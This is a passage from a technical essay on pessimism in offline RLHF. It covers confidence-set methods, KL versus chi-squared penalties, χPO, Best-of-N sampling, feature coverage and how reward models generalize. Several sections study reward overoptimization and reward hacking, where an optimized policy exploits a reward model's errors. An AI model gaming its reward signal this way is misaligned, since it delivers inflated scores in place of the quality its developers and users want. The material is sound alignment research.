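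The best response, $a_4$, never appears in the dataset, so its density ratio is infinite. The data still determine its value, because going from $a_3$ to $a_4$ adds the same feature as going from $a_2$ to $a_1$. This form of pessimism therefore differs from staying close to the responses that people labelled.

The dataset is about as lopsided as it could be. If the number of comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ grew with the rest of the dataset, the greedy method would also learn the weight of feature 1. But an optimizer that searches a huge number of responses for the highest score is likely to find features with weights inflated by a few chance verdicts, and more labels elsewhere won't correct those weights.

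### Keeping every reward function that fits

The penalty formula works for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but a neural network doesn't score responses that way. Zhan and colleagues removed that restriction with FREEHAND, a three-step method that accepts any class of reward functions containing the true reward.

1. Fit a reward model $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary RLHF.
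2. Collect every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a margin $\zeta$ of the best one. This is the confidence set $\mathcal{R}$, and with a suitable margin it contains the true reward with high probability.
3. Judge each policy by the member of the set that is least favorable to it, and return the policy that does best on this test:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)] \Big).$$

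The distribution $\mu$ is fixed in advance and is usually the one that generated one of the two responses in each comparison. Subtracting the average reward under $\mu$ removes the arbitrary additive constant from each reward function.

In the four-response example, an upset raises the fitted weight of feature 1 to about 1.4, the highest value the paper's limits allow. The single verdict is 80% likely under that weight and 27% likely under the true weight of −1. The log-likelihoods differ by about 1.1, so any margin a little above that keeps the true weight in the set. The worst case for $a_1$, measured against $a_3$, is then −0.9 or lower. With 10,000 comparisons, the worst case for $a_4$ is still slightly positive, so FREEHAND picks $a_4$.

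Pessimism can't make up for information missing from the labels. In the earlier example with tables and dialogues, if the confidence set contains exactly the two possible worlds, the policy with the best worst case draws half its answers from each set. Its regret is then 0.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee less.

FREEHAND comes with a single-policy coverage guarantee. With high probability, the regret against a target policy is at most of the order of

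$$\kappa \, C_r \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions, and $\kappa$ is large when people's verdicts are nearly deterministic. The coefficient $C_r$ compares a candidate's average mistake on the target policy's responses with its root-mean-square mistake on the dataset, and takes the worst candidate. If $\mu$ is the data distribution on one side of the comparisons, $C_r$ is never more than the square root of the largest density ratio for whole responses. It is zero when the target is $\mu$ itself, so the learned policy falls back on roughly that quality at worst.

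Step 3 is computationally hard in general because it requires searching all the reward functions that fit the data for every candidate policy. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that turns the confidence set into a penalty term. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues object that earlier pessimistic methods, including this one, depart from the theory or need unrealistic assumptions when applied to language models.

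### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Standard RLHF already includes a KL penalty, which is easy to compute. Zhu and colleagues thought it might be enough. They describe the regularization in InstructGPT as one way to introduce pessimism, and offer their theorem as a rationale for it. Huang and colleagues disagree, arguing that KL divergence is barely sensitive to the changes that matter most.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses from some set once in a million tries, and a new policy gives them 10% of the time. The rest of its behavior stays the same in proportion. Then

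$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 1.06, \qquad C = \frac{0.1^2}{10^{-6}} + 0.9^2 \approx 10{,}000.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty for this move is about 0.1 points of reward. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, all of it on this set, then each of these responses scores $0.01/\sqrt{10^{-6}} = 10$ points too high, which is possible if rewards span at least 10 points. The new policy's average score then overstates its true reward by a full point, so the error raises the penalized objective by 0.9 points after the KL penalty. The optimizer wouldn't stop at 10%, because the exact solution multiplies the odds of these responses by $e^{100}$, and the policy ends up producing almost nothing else.

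With the chi-squared divergence, which is $\frac12(C-1)$, in place of the KL divergence, the penalty for the same move is about 500 points. The best policy under that penalty gives these responses about once in 10,000 tries, and its score exceeds its true reward by 0.001.

Comparing the two penalties at the same $\beta$ is a bit unfair, since a developer could use a stronger KL penalty. A KL penalty with $\beta$ of about 0.86 would hold the one-in-a-million bad set to 10%, but it would also suppress real improvements. If the reference policy gives a kind of response 1% of the time, and that kind is truly better by one point, the stronger KL penalty lets its share rise to only 3%. The chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ lets it rise to 11%, while limiting the bad set far more strictly.

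The problem gets worse for rarer responses. If rewards have no upper limit, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 can still be wrong by 10,000 points on a set of responses with a total probability of one in a trillion. Moving 10% of the probability onto that set requires a KL divergence of 2.4 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), little more than double the earlier figure, but the score then overstates the true reward by an average of 1,000 points.

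Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Putting probability $q$ on a set of responses with reference probability $p$ adds roughly $q \ln(1/p)$ to the KL divergence and raises the expected score by $q$ times the reward model's error on those responses. If errors grow faster than $\ln(1/p)$ as responses get rarer, an optimizer can choose ever rarer responses and ever smaller $q$, so that the score rises without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero and the true reward stays about the same. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones are more common than under any exponential distribution. The paper also shows that a KL penalty can work when errors are light-tailed, and its measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails. That weakens the heavy-tailed result as an explanation of present overoptimization, though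 bounded errors can still be harmful, as the 10-point example shows.

### Why the chi-squared penalty is about right

A penalty of $\beta\, C(\pi)$ changes the earlier regret bound for a policy that simply maximizes the score to

$$\text{Regret} \le \sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}\,\varepsilon + \beta\, C(\pi^\star) + \Big[\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\,\varepsilon - \beta\, C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The negative part of the bracket grows faster than the positive part, so the bracket can't exceed $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ whatever policy the optimizer picks, and the bound no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage. With $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)})$, the whole bound becomes $2\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}\,\varepsilon$. For a comparator with a coefficient of 25 and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.5, compared with 1.25 for a greedy policy with a coefficient of 400.

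A KL penalty doesn't produce this cancellation. The coverage coefficient can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence, so the positive part of the bracket can outgrow the negative part.

### Changing one line of DPO

Huang and colleagues turned this into a method that needs no separate reward model, by modifying direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023. DPO begins with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Solving it for the reward gives

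$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels in every comparison, and one can fit the policy to the verdicts directly:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right).$$

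The same trick works for other penalties. If the penalty is the average of some function $f$ of the density ratio $z$ under the reference policy, the derivative $f'(z)$ takes the place of the logarithm. For the chi-squared divergence, $f(z) = \frac12 (z-1)^2$. There is a snag, because the best policy under this penalty may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back in, which keeps every probability positive:

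$$f(z) = \tfrac12 (z-1)^2 + z \log z, \qquad f'(z) = z + \log z.$$

Putting $z + \log z$ where DPO has $\log z$ gives chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. (The method also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to twice the range of the reward.) DPO can account for a high implied reward only by making a response exponentially more likely, but in χPO the density ratio itself counts towards the reward, so a modest increase is enough. The two methods therefore have very different limits on how much likelier than under the reference policy their ideal policies can make a response. For rewards between 0 and 1:

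| $\beta$ | KL penalty: at most $e^{1/\beta}$ | χPO penalty: at most $1 + 1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 21 |
| 0.005 | about $10^{87}$ | 201 |

Theorem 3.1 of the paper is the resulting guarantee. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $R$ the maximum reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the model can represent, and $V$ a bound on the differences in reward that those policies imply. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret against every comparator at once is at most of the order of

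$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\star) \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\, C(\pi^\star) + \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{V^2 e^{4R} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For any one comparator, a suitable $\beta$ reduces this to the order of the first term. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy under the combined penalty.

The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much better than another, nearly every comparison favors it, which gives little information about how much better it is. For rewards between 0 and 5 the factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for showing the dependence on coverage than for calculating a number for a real model.

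The theorem also assumes that a true reward can explain the preferences. When preferences are circular, covering a single policy is not enough for any guarantee. For this case, Huang and colleagues propose an iterated version in which the policy competes against itself. It works if, for every policy, the data cover a response strategy that does nearly as well against that policy as any other strategy would. This condition requires the data to cover more than one policy, but far fewer than all of them.

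### Where DPO fails on the same labels

A constructed example compares the two methods. Half of the time, the reference policy gives a safe response with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/(2n)$. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. All remaining probability is on a fourth response, which also has a reward of 0.

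There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the $n$ comparisons. Both hypotheses then fit the labels equally well, and the fitting procedure may select the wrong one. No method can reliably find the excellent response in that case. But the safe response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a good method should do at least as well as that response.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and the wrong hypothesis, DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ gives the worthless rare response 69% of the time, and its regret against the safe response is 0.34. With the same $\beta$ and hypothesis, χPO gives the rare response 0.05% of the time, and its regret is about 0.0004. DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% under the reference policy to 31%, even though the safe response did well in the comparisons. This matches the puzzling fact that DPO training in practice often makes both the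 preferred and the rejected responses less likely.

In this small example, a larger $\beta$ prevents DPO's failure. At $\beta = 0.11$, its regret is about 0.01. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every $\beta$. In that construction, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also stops the policy from improving enough. A third method, which adds an imitation term to DPO to keep the policy near the reference responses, also fails in that construction.

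Their experiment on real text is small. They trained Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, to summarize posts from the standard TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline. The numbers are averages over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
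| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The labels are identical in both columns, so scarce information can't explain why DPO collapses to 0.5%. This is good evidence that the algorithm causes the collapse, but weaker evidence that χPO makes better models. At one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$, a common setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO mostly protects a developer who trains for too long or sets $\beta$ too low, and even χPO dropped to 48% after four epochs at the higher $\beta$.

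### Drawing more responses

Best-of-N sampling has no $\beta$, so the number of draws has to serve two purposes. Drawing more responses raises the chance of including a good one, but also the chance of including one with a large reward-model error.

To be the winner, a response has to be among the $N$ draws, so Best-of-N can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely as it was. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most $N$, and its average reward-model error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. In the Best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues prove that once $N$ is large enough, the regret is at most of the order of

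$$R \cdot \frac{C(\pi^\star) \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The part that grows with $N$ is not just a weakness of the proof. For any large enough $N$, there are problems on which the regret is at least of the order of $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, even though the data cover the comparator well. Suppose every response is worth 0.5 except one that is worth 0, which the reference policy gives once in 400 tries. The reward model scores that response 1 and is right about all the others, so its error is 0.05. Best-of-N returns the worthless response 1% of the time with 4 draws, 22% with 100 draws, and more than 99% with 2,000 draws.

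Choosing the best $N$ reduces Best-of-N's regret, but only to the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lower bound for every algorithm is of the order of $\varepsilon$. At an error of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage. For every choice of $N$, there is a problem on which Best-of-N does at least this badly. However, if the data satisfy the stricter condition of uniform coverage, a well-chosen $N$ reduces the regret to the order of $\sqrt{C_\infty(\pi^\star)}\,\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor.

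The paper's alternative is InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty while sampling and requires no training. It draws $N$ responses, scores them, and calculates a cutoff $\lambda$ such that the weights

$$w(y) = \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

average to 1 over the draws. It then goes through the responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one that it accepts. Responses that score below the cutoff have no chance. Above it, the chance rises in a straight line with the score, so a very high score on a very rare response gives that response only a limited boost. In the example with the worthless response, $\beta = 0.1$ keeps its share at about 1.5%, however many more responses the method draws.

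With the right $\beta$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}\,\varepsilon$. This matches the lower bound of Proposition 2.3 up to constants, so no other algorithm can improve the worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. This algorithm needs on the order of $R/\beta$ draws, up to logarithms. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way can take $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, which is nearly half a billion when $R/\beta = 20$.

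Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models of increasing size. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | Parameters | Change in accuracy, InferenceTimePessimism | Change in accuracy, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.0% | +12.1% |
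| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +12.4% | +13.1% |

With the weakest reward model, Best-of-N made the answers worse than the base model's. Pessimism prevented this damage, but its gain of 0.9% over the base model is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, Best-of-N did no damage and performed as well as pessimism. The results on two other benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, are similar, though many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favors pessimism, because the table uses the best $\beta$ for each case but a fixed number of draws for Best-of-N.

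The authors suspect that the gap is so small because of the tasks. When an answer is simply right or wrong, the best policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, so its largest density ratio equals the average. In theory, Best-of-N is nearly optimal in this case. The authors expect a larger gap for finer judgements, such as whether a whole proof is correct, but haven't tested this.

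### Setting the strength of the penalty

The best $\beta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}$, and a developer knows neither the error $\varepsilon$ nor the coverage $C(\pi^\star)$. Held-out comparisons give a rough estimate of the error, but the coverage depends on which policy is best, which depends on the true reward. In the χPO paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to choose the ideal $\beta$ from data.

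They do offer a default that depends only on an assumed value for the error, not on coverage, but regret then grows with $C(\pi^\star)$ instead of its square root. For a coefficient of 25 and an error of 0.05, setting $\beta = \varepsilon/2$ in the simple bound above gives 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the ideal choice. A guarantee of 0.9 is nearly worthless when rewards range from 0 to 1.

Trying several values and keeping the best would solve the problem if the developer could measure true reward. In the GSM8K experiment this was easy because the correct answers were available. In RLHF it means asking people to judge the new policy's responses, which is no longer offline learning. Old comparisons are a poor substitute because they contain few of the responses on which the candidate policies differ most. Every method with a penalty has this problem, including DPO. On some problems, though,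 Best-of-N can't reach the optimal rate even if the developer knows the error and the coverage in advance.

### What caution gives up

In the constructed example with two rare responses, the pessimistic policy gets a reward of 0.5, although one of the rare responses has a reward of 1. That policy is the correct choice given the available labels, but if a developer can collect more labels later, it is a bad way to learn about the rare responses because it almost never gives them.

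*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The experimenters trained a pool of policies offline, used fixed criteria to pick the most optimistic and the most pessimistic, and trained each for another 100,000 steps on a live task. The pessimistic policy adapted better when the live task was the same as in the offline data, and the optimistic one did better when the task was new. The right amount of pessimism therefore depended on whether the task would change, which nobody knew during offline training. However, the second stage used real rewards from the simulator, which RLHF doesn't have.

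*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) is closer to RLHF and harder for defenders of pessimism to explain. It tests the common advice that conservative offline training is a safe foundation for later training. The experiment trained the language model Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version online against the scores of three smaller learned reward models and tracked its true accuracy on GSM8K. The paper concludes that conservative offline training amplified reward hacking in the online stage.

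The paper attributes this to less varied responses. A high $\beta$ in DPO made the policy less random, so its responses came from a narrow part of the reward models' training distribution. As $\beta$ rose, the reward models' scores differed more from each other and online optimization exploited their errors faster, even though one would expect the models to be reliable on such responses.

This result is consistent with the theorems on pessimism. The conservative training was DPO with a strong KL penalty, not χPO, and a single-policy guarantee applies to the policy that pessimistic optimization produces, not to policies later trained from it. But developers train in several stages, and a method that is safe on its own may produce a poor starting point for the next stage. The result also counts against a simple reading of coverage, that staying near the training data is enough to make a reward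 model's scores trustworthy.

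## The case that real reward models are not worst cases

The lower bounds come from hard problems where the true reward can change on some responses without changing on any others. In the example with tables and dialogues, knowing people's other preferences doesn't help predict which format they value.

Human judgement is hardly like the worst cases. Someone who likes a clear explanation of photosynthesis will probably like a clear explanation of fermentation too, and a learner that can use this pattern can estimate the reward for responses nobody has labelled. This is an objection to the barrier view's fourth premise, that nothing the developer knows about human judgement rules out the hard rewards or makes them improbable.

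### Covering features instead of responses

Density ratios treat responses as unrelated, which is the right way to measure coverage only if each response could have any reward, regardless of the others' rewards. The coefficient $C_r$ in Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND guarantee also depends on which reward functions are possible.

For a candidate reward function $r$, let $e_r(a,b)$ be its mistake about the difference in true reward between responses $a$ and $b$. Let $\pi$ be the target policy and $\mu$ the distribution of responses on one side of the comparisons. Then

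$$C_r = \sup_{r} \; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \mu}\big[e_r(a,b)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(a,b)^2\big]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Because $C_r$ takes the place of $\sqrt{C}$ in the regret bound, its square is the number to compare with a coverage coefficient. If every function is a possible reward, this is no improvement on the largest density ratio, but with fewer possible rewards it can be much smaller.

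Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, such as whether a response contains a worked example and whether it ends with a summary. Half of the comparisons pair a response that has only a worked example, with features (1,0), with a plain response, (0,0). The other half pair a response that has only a summary, (0,1), with a plain one. No response in the dataset has both features, so a policy that always gives (1,1) responses has an infinite density ratio, and bounds based on density ratios provide no guarantee for it.

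Now let a candidate be wrong by $\delta_1$ about the first weight and by $\delta_2$ about the second. Its mistake on the new response, relative to a plain one, is $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, so

$$C_r = \max_{\delta_1, \delta_2} \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{\sqrt{\frac12 \delta_1^2 + \frac12 \delta_2^2}} = 2,$$

with the maximum at $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the comparisons is off by at most 0.1 on a kind of response that nobody labelled. A coverage coefficient of 4 would give the same bound.

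The gain can be far larger for long responses, which is where the barrier view gets its most alarming numbers. Suppose there are 20 features, the reference policy includes each of them independently half of the time, and people compare pairs of its responses. A policy that always includes all 20 has a density ratio of $2^{20}$, about a million. But two random responses differ in each feature with a variance of $\frac12$, and the target policy exceeds the reference average by $\frac12$ in each, so for a weighted sum

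$$C_r^2 \le 20 \times \frac{(1/2)^2}{1/2} = 10.$$

The guarantee also grows with the number of weights to estimate, so 200 is a fairer number to compare with the million. That reduction is still large enough to make a hopeless problem manageable.

This argument requires two conditions, one of which is that the features vary separately in the data. In the earlier example with formal and casual paragraphs, the reward was also a simple sum, but $C_r$ is infinite because every response in the data had exactly one formal paragraph.

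The other condition, called realizability, is that the true reward is one of the candidates. For example, people might like worked examples and summaries but find a response with both too long. The true reward then has a third term for the combination. If the developer includes that term in the candidates, $C_r$ is infinite, because no comparison involves a response with both. Leaving it out keeps $C_r$ at 2 but makes the guarantee false. More comparisons of the same kind can't show which class of rewards is right, so the developer has to find that out another way.

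### An optimizer looks for the errors

Someone who thinks overoptimization is unavoidable can answer that typical errors don't matter, because an optimizer searches for the responses that the reward model overrates. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses.

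Choosing the highest-scoring response favors overrated ones even without any such shift. If 1,000 equally good responses have scoring errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring response is overrated by 0.16 on average, more than three times the standard deviation.

This alone doesn't lower true quality, though. If true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring response of 1,000 is on average 0.29 better than an ordinary one, and its score overstates the improvement by 0.07. For true quality to fall, large errors must be more common than large improvements, or the optimizer must be able to keep moving in some direction while the errors grow.

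With enough structure, neither happens. In the two-feature example, the reward model misjudges the difference between any two of the four kinds of response by at most 0.1, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response has a regret of at most 0.1. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) states the general principle that a supervised learner needs only a reasonable number of examples if the features in the data span every direction and the target function is in the learner's function class. This principle applies to reward models because fitting one to labels is supervised learning.

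Problems arise when features are correlated in the data. Length is the standard example, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model may learn that length predicts preference. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of substance and length, and the difference in each between compared responses has a variance of 1. The table shows the factor by which a typical error can grow at different correlations between the two.

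| Correlation in the data | One more unit of both | One more unit of length only | Ten more units of length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 71 |

When length and substance are highly correlated, the comparisons determine their combined value precisely but barely constrain how much each contributes. A reward model that attributes half of that value to length predicts the verdicts almost as well as one that attributes none to it. A language model can add length more easily than substance, so optimization pushes it toward responses where the reward model is least reliable. The reward here is exactly linear and the model class is correct, which makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee is weak for changes that add length without substance.

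### How much structure is enough

Weighted sums are only one kind of structure. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) identifies exactly which kinds are sufficient in a simplified setting where each response is either good or bad. For each training prompt, the reference policy generates $k$ responses and the learner learns which are good. The reference policy then generates $k$ responses to a new prompt, and the learner has to pick a good one. The learner knows a class of reward functions that contains the true one, and at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the reference policy's responses to any prompt are good.

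(This last assumption is about coverage. A policy that gives only the good responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy, has a coverage coefficient of at most $1/\gamma$.)

The answer depends on a number called the alignment dimension. Take $d$ pairs of responses, each with its prompt. The class shatters these pairs if, for every one of the $2^d$ ways to name a winner in each pair, it contains a reward function under which all the named winners are good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters some set of $d$ pairs, or infinity if there is no largest. Theorem 1 of the paper states that a learner can reach any desired accuracy with finitely many labels, whatever the true reward in the class, if and only if this dimension is finite.

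Structure here means that labels on some pairs constrain the labels on others. For example, responses might be formatted as either tables or dialogues. If the same format is good on every prompt, there are only two possible reward functions and the dimension is 1, so labels on some prompts determine the labels on all the others. If the good format can change from prompt to prompt without any pattern, the dimension is infinite, and labels on old prompts don't help predict labels on new ones.

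The proof that a finite dimension is necessary repeats the two-world argument many times. With $m$ training prompts, the learner has seen responses from at most $mk$ pairs. If the class shatters $4mk^2$ pairs, then with probability at least three quarters, every response to the new prompt comes from a pair the learner has never seen, and its pick is no better than a coin toss.

For the other direction, Hanneke and colleagues give a method that works whenever the dimension is finite:

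1. Take one random pair from each training prompt's responses and keep those pairs with one good and one bad response.
2. Train a comparator on them that predicts which response of a pair is the good one.
3. For a new prompt, compare every pair among the $k$ responses and return one with the most wins.

Suppose $B$ of the $k$ responses are bad and the comparator is right about every mixed pair. Each good response then beats all $B$ bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other $B-1$ bad ones, so the winner of the tournament is always good.

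The method needs a lot of labels. If 10% of responses are good and the learner may fail 5% of the time, the proof requires 37 responses per prompt, which make 666 pairs, and the comparator can be wrong on at most about one pair in 27,000. The proof also requires tens of thousands of labelled prompts per unit of dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem shows which classes are learnable at all, and shouldn't be used to estimate a labelling budget.

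### When learning a score first is a mistake

One of the paper's examples seems to count against RLHF itself, because learning a reward and then optimizing it fails even though the class is easy to learn. Suppose responses come in 21 lengths. For each prompt, responses up to a cut-off length are good and longer ones are bad, and the cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. The reference policy gives the longest good response half the time and the next longer one, which is bad, the other half.

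The alignment dimension is zero, since a longer response is never good when a shorter one is bad. Picking the shortest response always works and needs no labels. But suppose the learner first fits a fixed function that classifies each response as good or bad, and later picks a response classified as good, breaking ties at random. With cut-offs equally likely to fall anywhere among the first 20 lengths, any such learner fails on at least 47.5% of new prompts where both responses turn up, because for most cut-offs its function either can't separate the two responses or is wrong about as often as it is right.

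The failure occurs because the score can take only two values. A score that falls steadily with length would solve the problem, and reward models in RLHF give real-valued scores. Hanneke and colleagues say that their example doesn't rule out real-valued scores, and they leave the question open. The example is therefore a weak argument against ordinary reward models.

Another of their examples is harder for the pessimistic methods of the previous section to handle. There are two responses, $a$ and $b$. On every prompt except one, $a$ is good and $b$ may be good or bad. On the exception, which the learner doesn't know, $b$ is good and $a$ may be good or bad. The labels can't rule out that a new prompt is the exception, so both responses are bad in the worst case, and a pessimistic method can't choose between them. But the alignment dimension is 1, and a learner that takes into account how rare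 the exception is can succeed by choosing $a$.

All this assumes noiseless labels, rewards of 0 or 1, and a learner that only selects among the reference policy's responses. Hanneke and colleagues point out that this setting fits tasks where a program checks the answer. They leave open the case closer to RLHF, with real-valued rewards and pairwise comparisons of responses.

### Barriers in problems with several steps

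Even a correct class and good coverage are sometimes not enough. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that realizability often doesn't suffice in reinforcement learning, where each action affects the situation the next one is taken in. Learners there usually estimate a value function, which is the expected total reward after each action.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The class contains just two candidate value functions, one of which is correct, and the data cover every policy with density ratios of at most 16. Still, the number of records any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations, or states, which can be arbitrarily large.

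In the construction, only the first decision matters. One action has a known reward of 3/8 (ignoring discounting). The other leads to a random state from a hidden group, where the reward is 1 with some probability and otherwise 0. In one family of problems, the hidden group is half of the intermediate states and the probability is 1/4. In the other, the group is a quarter of the states and the probability is 1/2. The dataset mixes the hidden group with states that no policy can reach and leaves out the rewards that would distinguish them. In both families, one eighth of the records from intermediate states lead to the reward of 1. To distinguish the families, a learner has to see the same states several times, which takes more data as the number of states grows.

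Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^*$-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, extend the barrier to data that cover only the best policy. Their result holds even with Bellman completeness, a common extra assumption under which calculating values one step backwards from any candidate value function gives another function in the class. In their example, the learner can identify which later action is safe in one of two groups of states, but it can't determine which first action leads to that group. It can therefore be unable to choose the right policy even with only four candidate value functions.

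Very little of this carries over to a reward model for single responses. The reward model learns the value of a whole response from labels on whole responses, so it doesn't have to work backwards from later steps. The transitions are also known and deterministic, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. Foster and colleagues explain that their construction needs random transitions, and that an existing method learns efficiently under the same coverage when transitions are deterministic. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) treats a line of such lower bounds as tangential to one-step problems because they generally grow exponentially with the number of steps.

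The barriers become relevant when a model holds a long conversation or works with tools, because it can't predict exactly what the user or the tool will return. Che lists a 2024 result showing that complete records of such episodes make learning feasible if the data cover all policies and the class contains every policy's value function. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds even with complete records when the data cover only one policy. Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make these problems easier, including a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which RLHF already has.

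### How reward models extend their labels

For single responses, then, the question is whether real reward models have learned the right structure. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the entries in a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. If the representation stays fixed, this is the linear case above, with the entries as features. An implicit reward model, the kind that DPO trains, computes the score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the response's density ratio.

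In one experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the training data, four ways of agreeing ranked above four ways of disagreeing, and the test used paraphrases of these replies.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original replies | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on paraphrases | 100% | about 2% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Training the implicit model to score one way of agreeing higher had lowered its scores for other ways of agreeing. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit model's dependence on specific tokens. An update to an explicit model raises the score of any response whose representation resembles that of the preferred response, but the effect of an update to an implicit model also depends on whether the two responses share the same words. In a simplified setting with one-token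 responses, they prove that an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens absent from the training data, while an explicit model can if the representations are well organized.

Both models learned from the same labels and started from the same language model, so density ratios can't explain the difference. This is good evidence for the objection, because a learner's inferences about unlabelled responses depended on how it represented them. χPO may have the same weakness, since it also derives its reward from the policy's own probabilities, but the experiments didn't include it.

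The contrast was milder on ordinary preference data. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, explicit models did better than implicit ones, but both lost accuracy. When the task shifted from chat to mathematics and code, implicit models did about as well as explicit ones or better.

Other measurements also show partial generalization. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. This test is crude, however, and an optimized policy is unlikely to write responses with random words in them.

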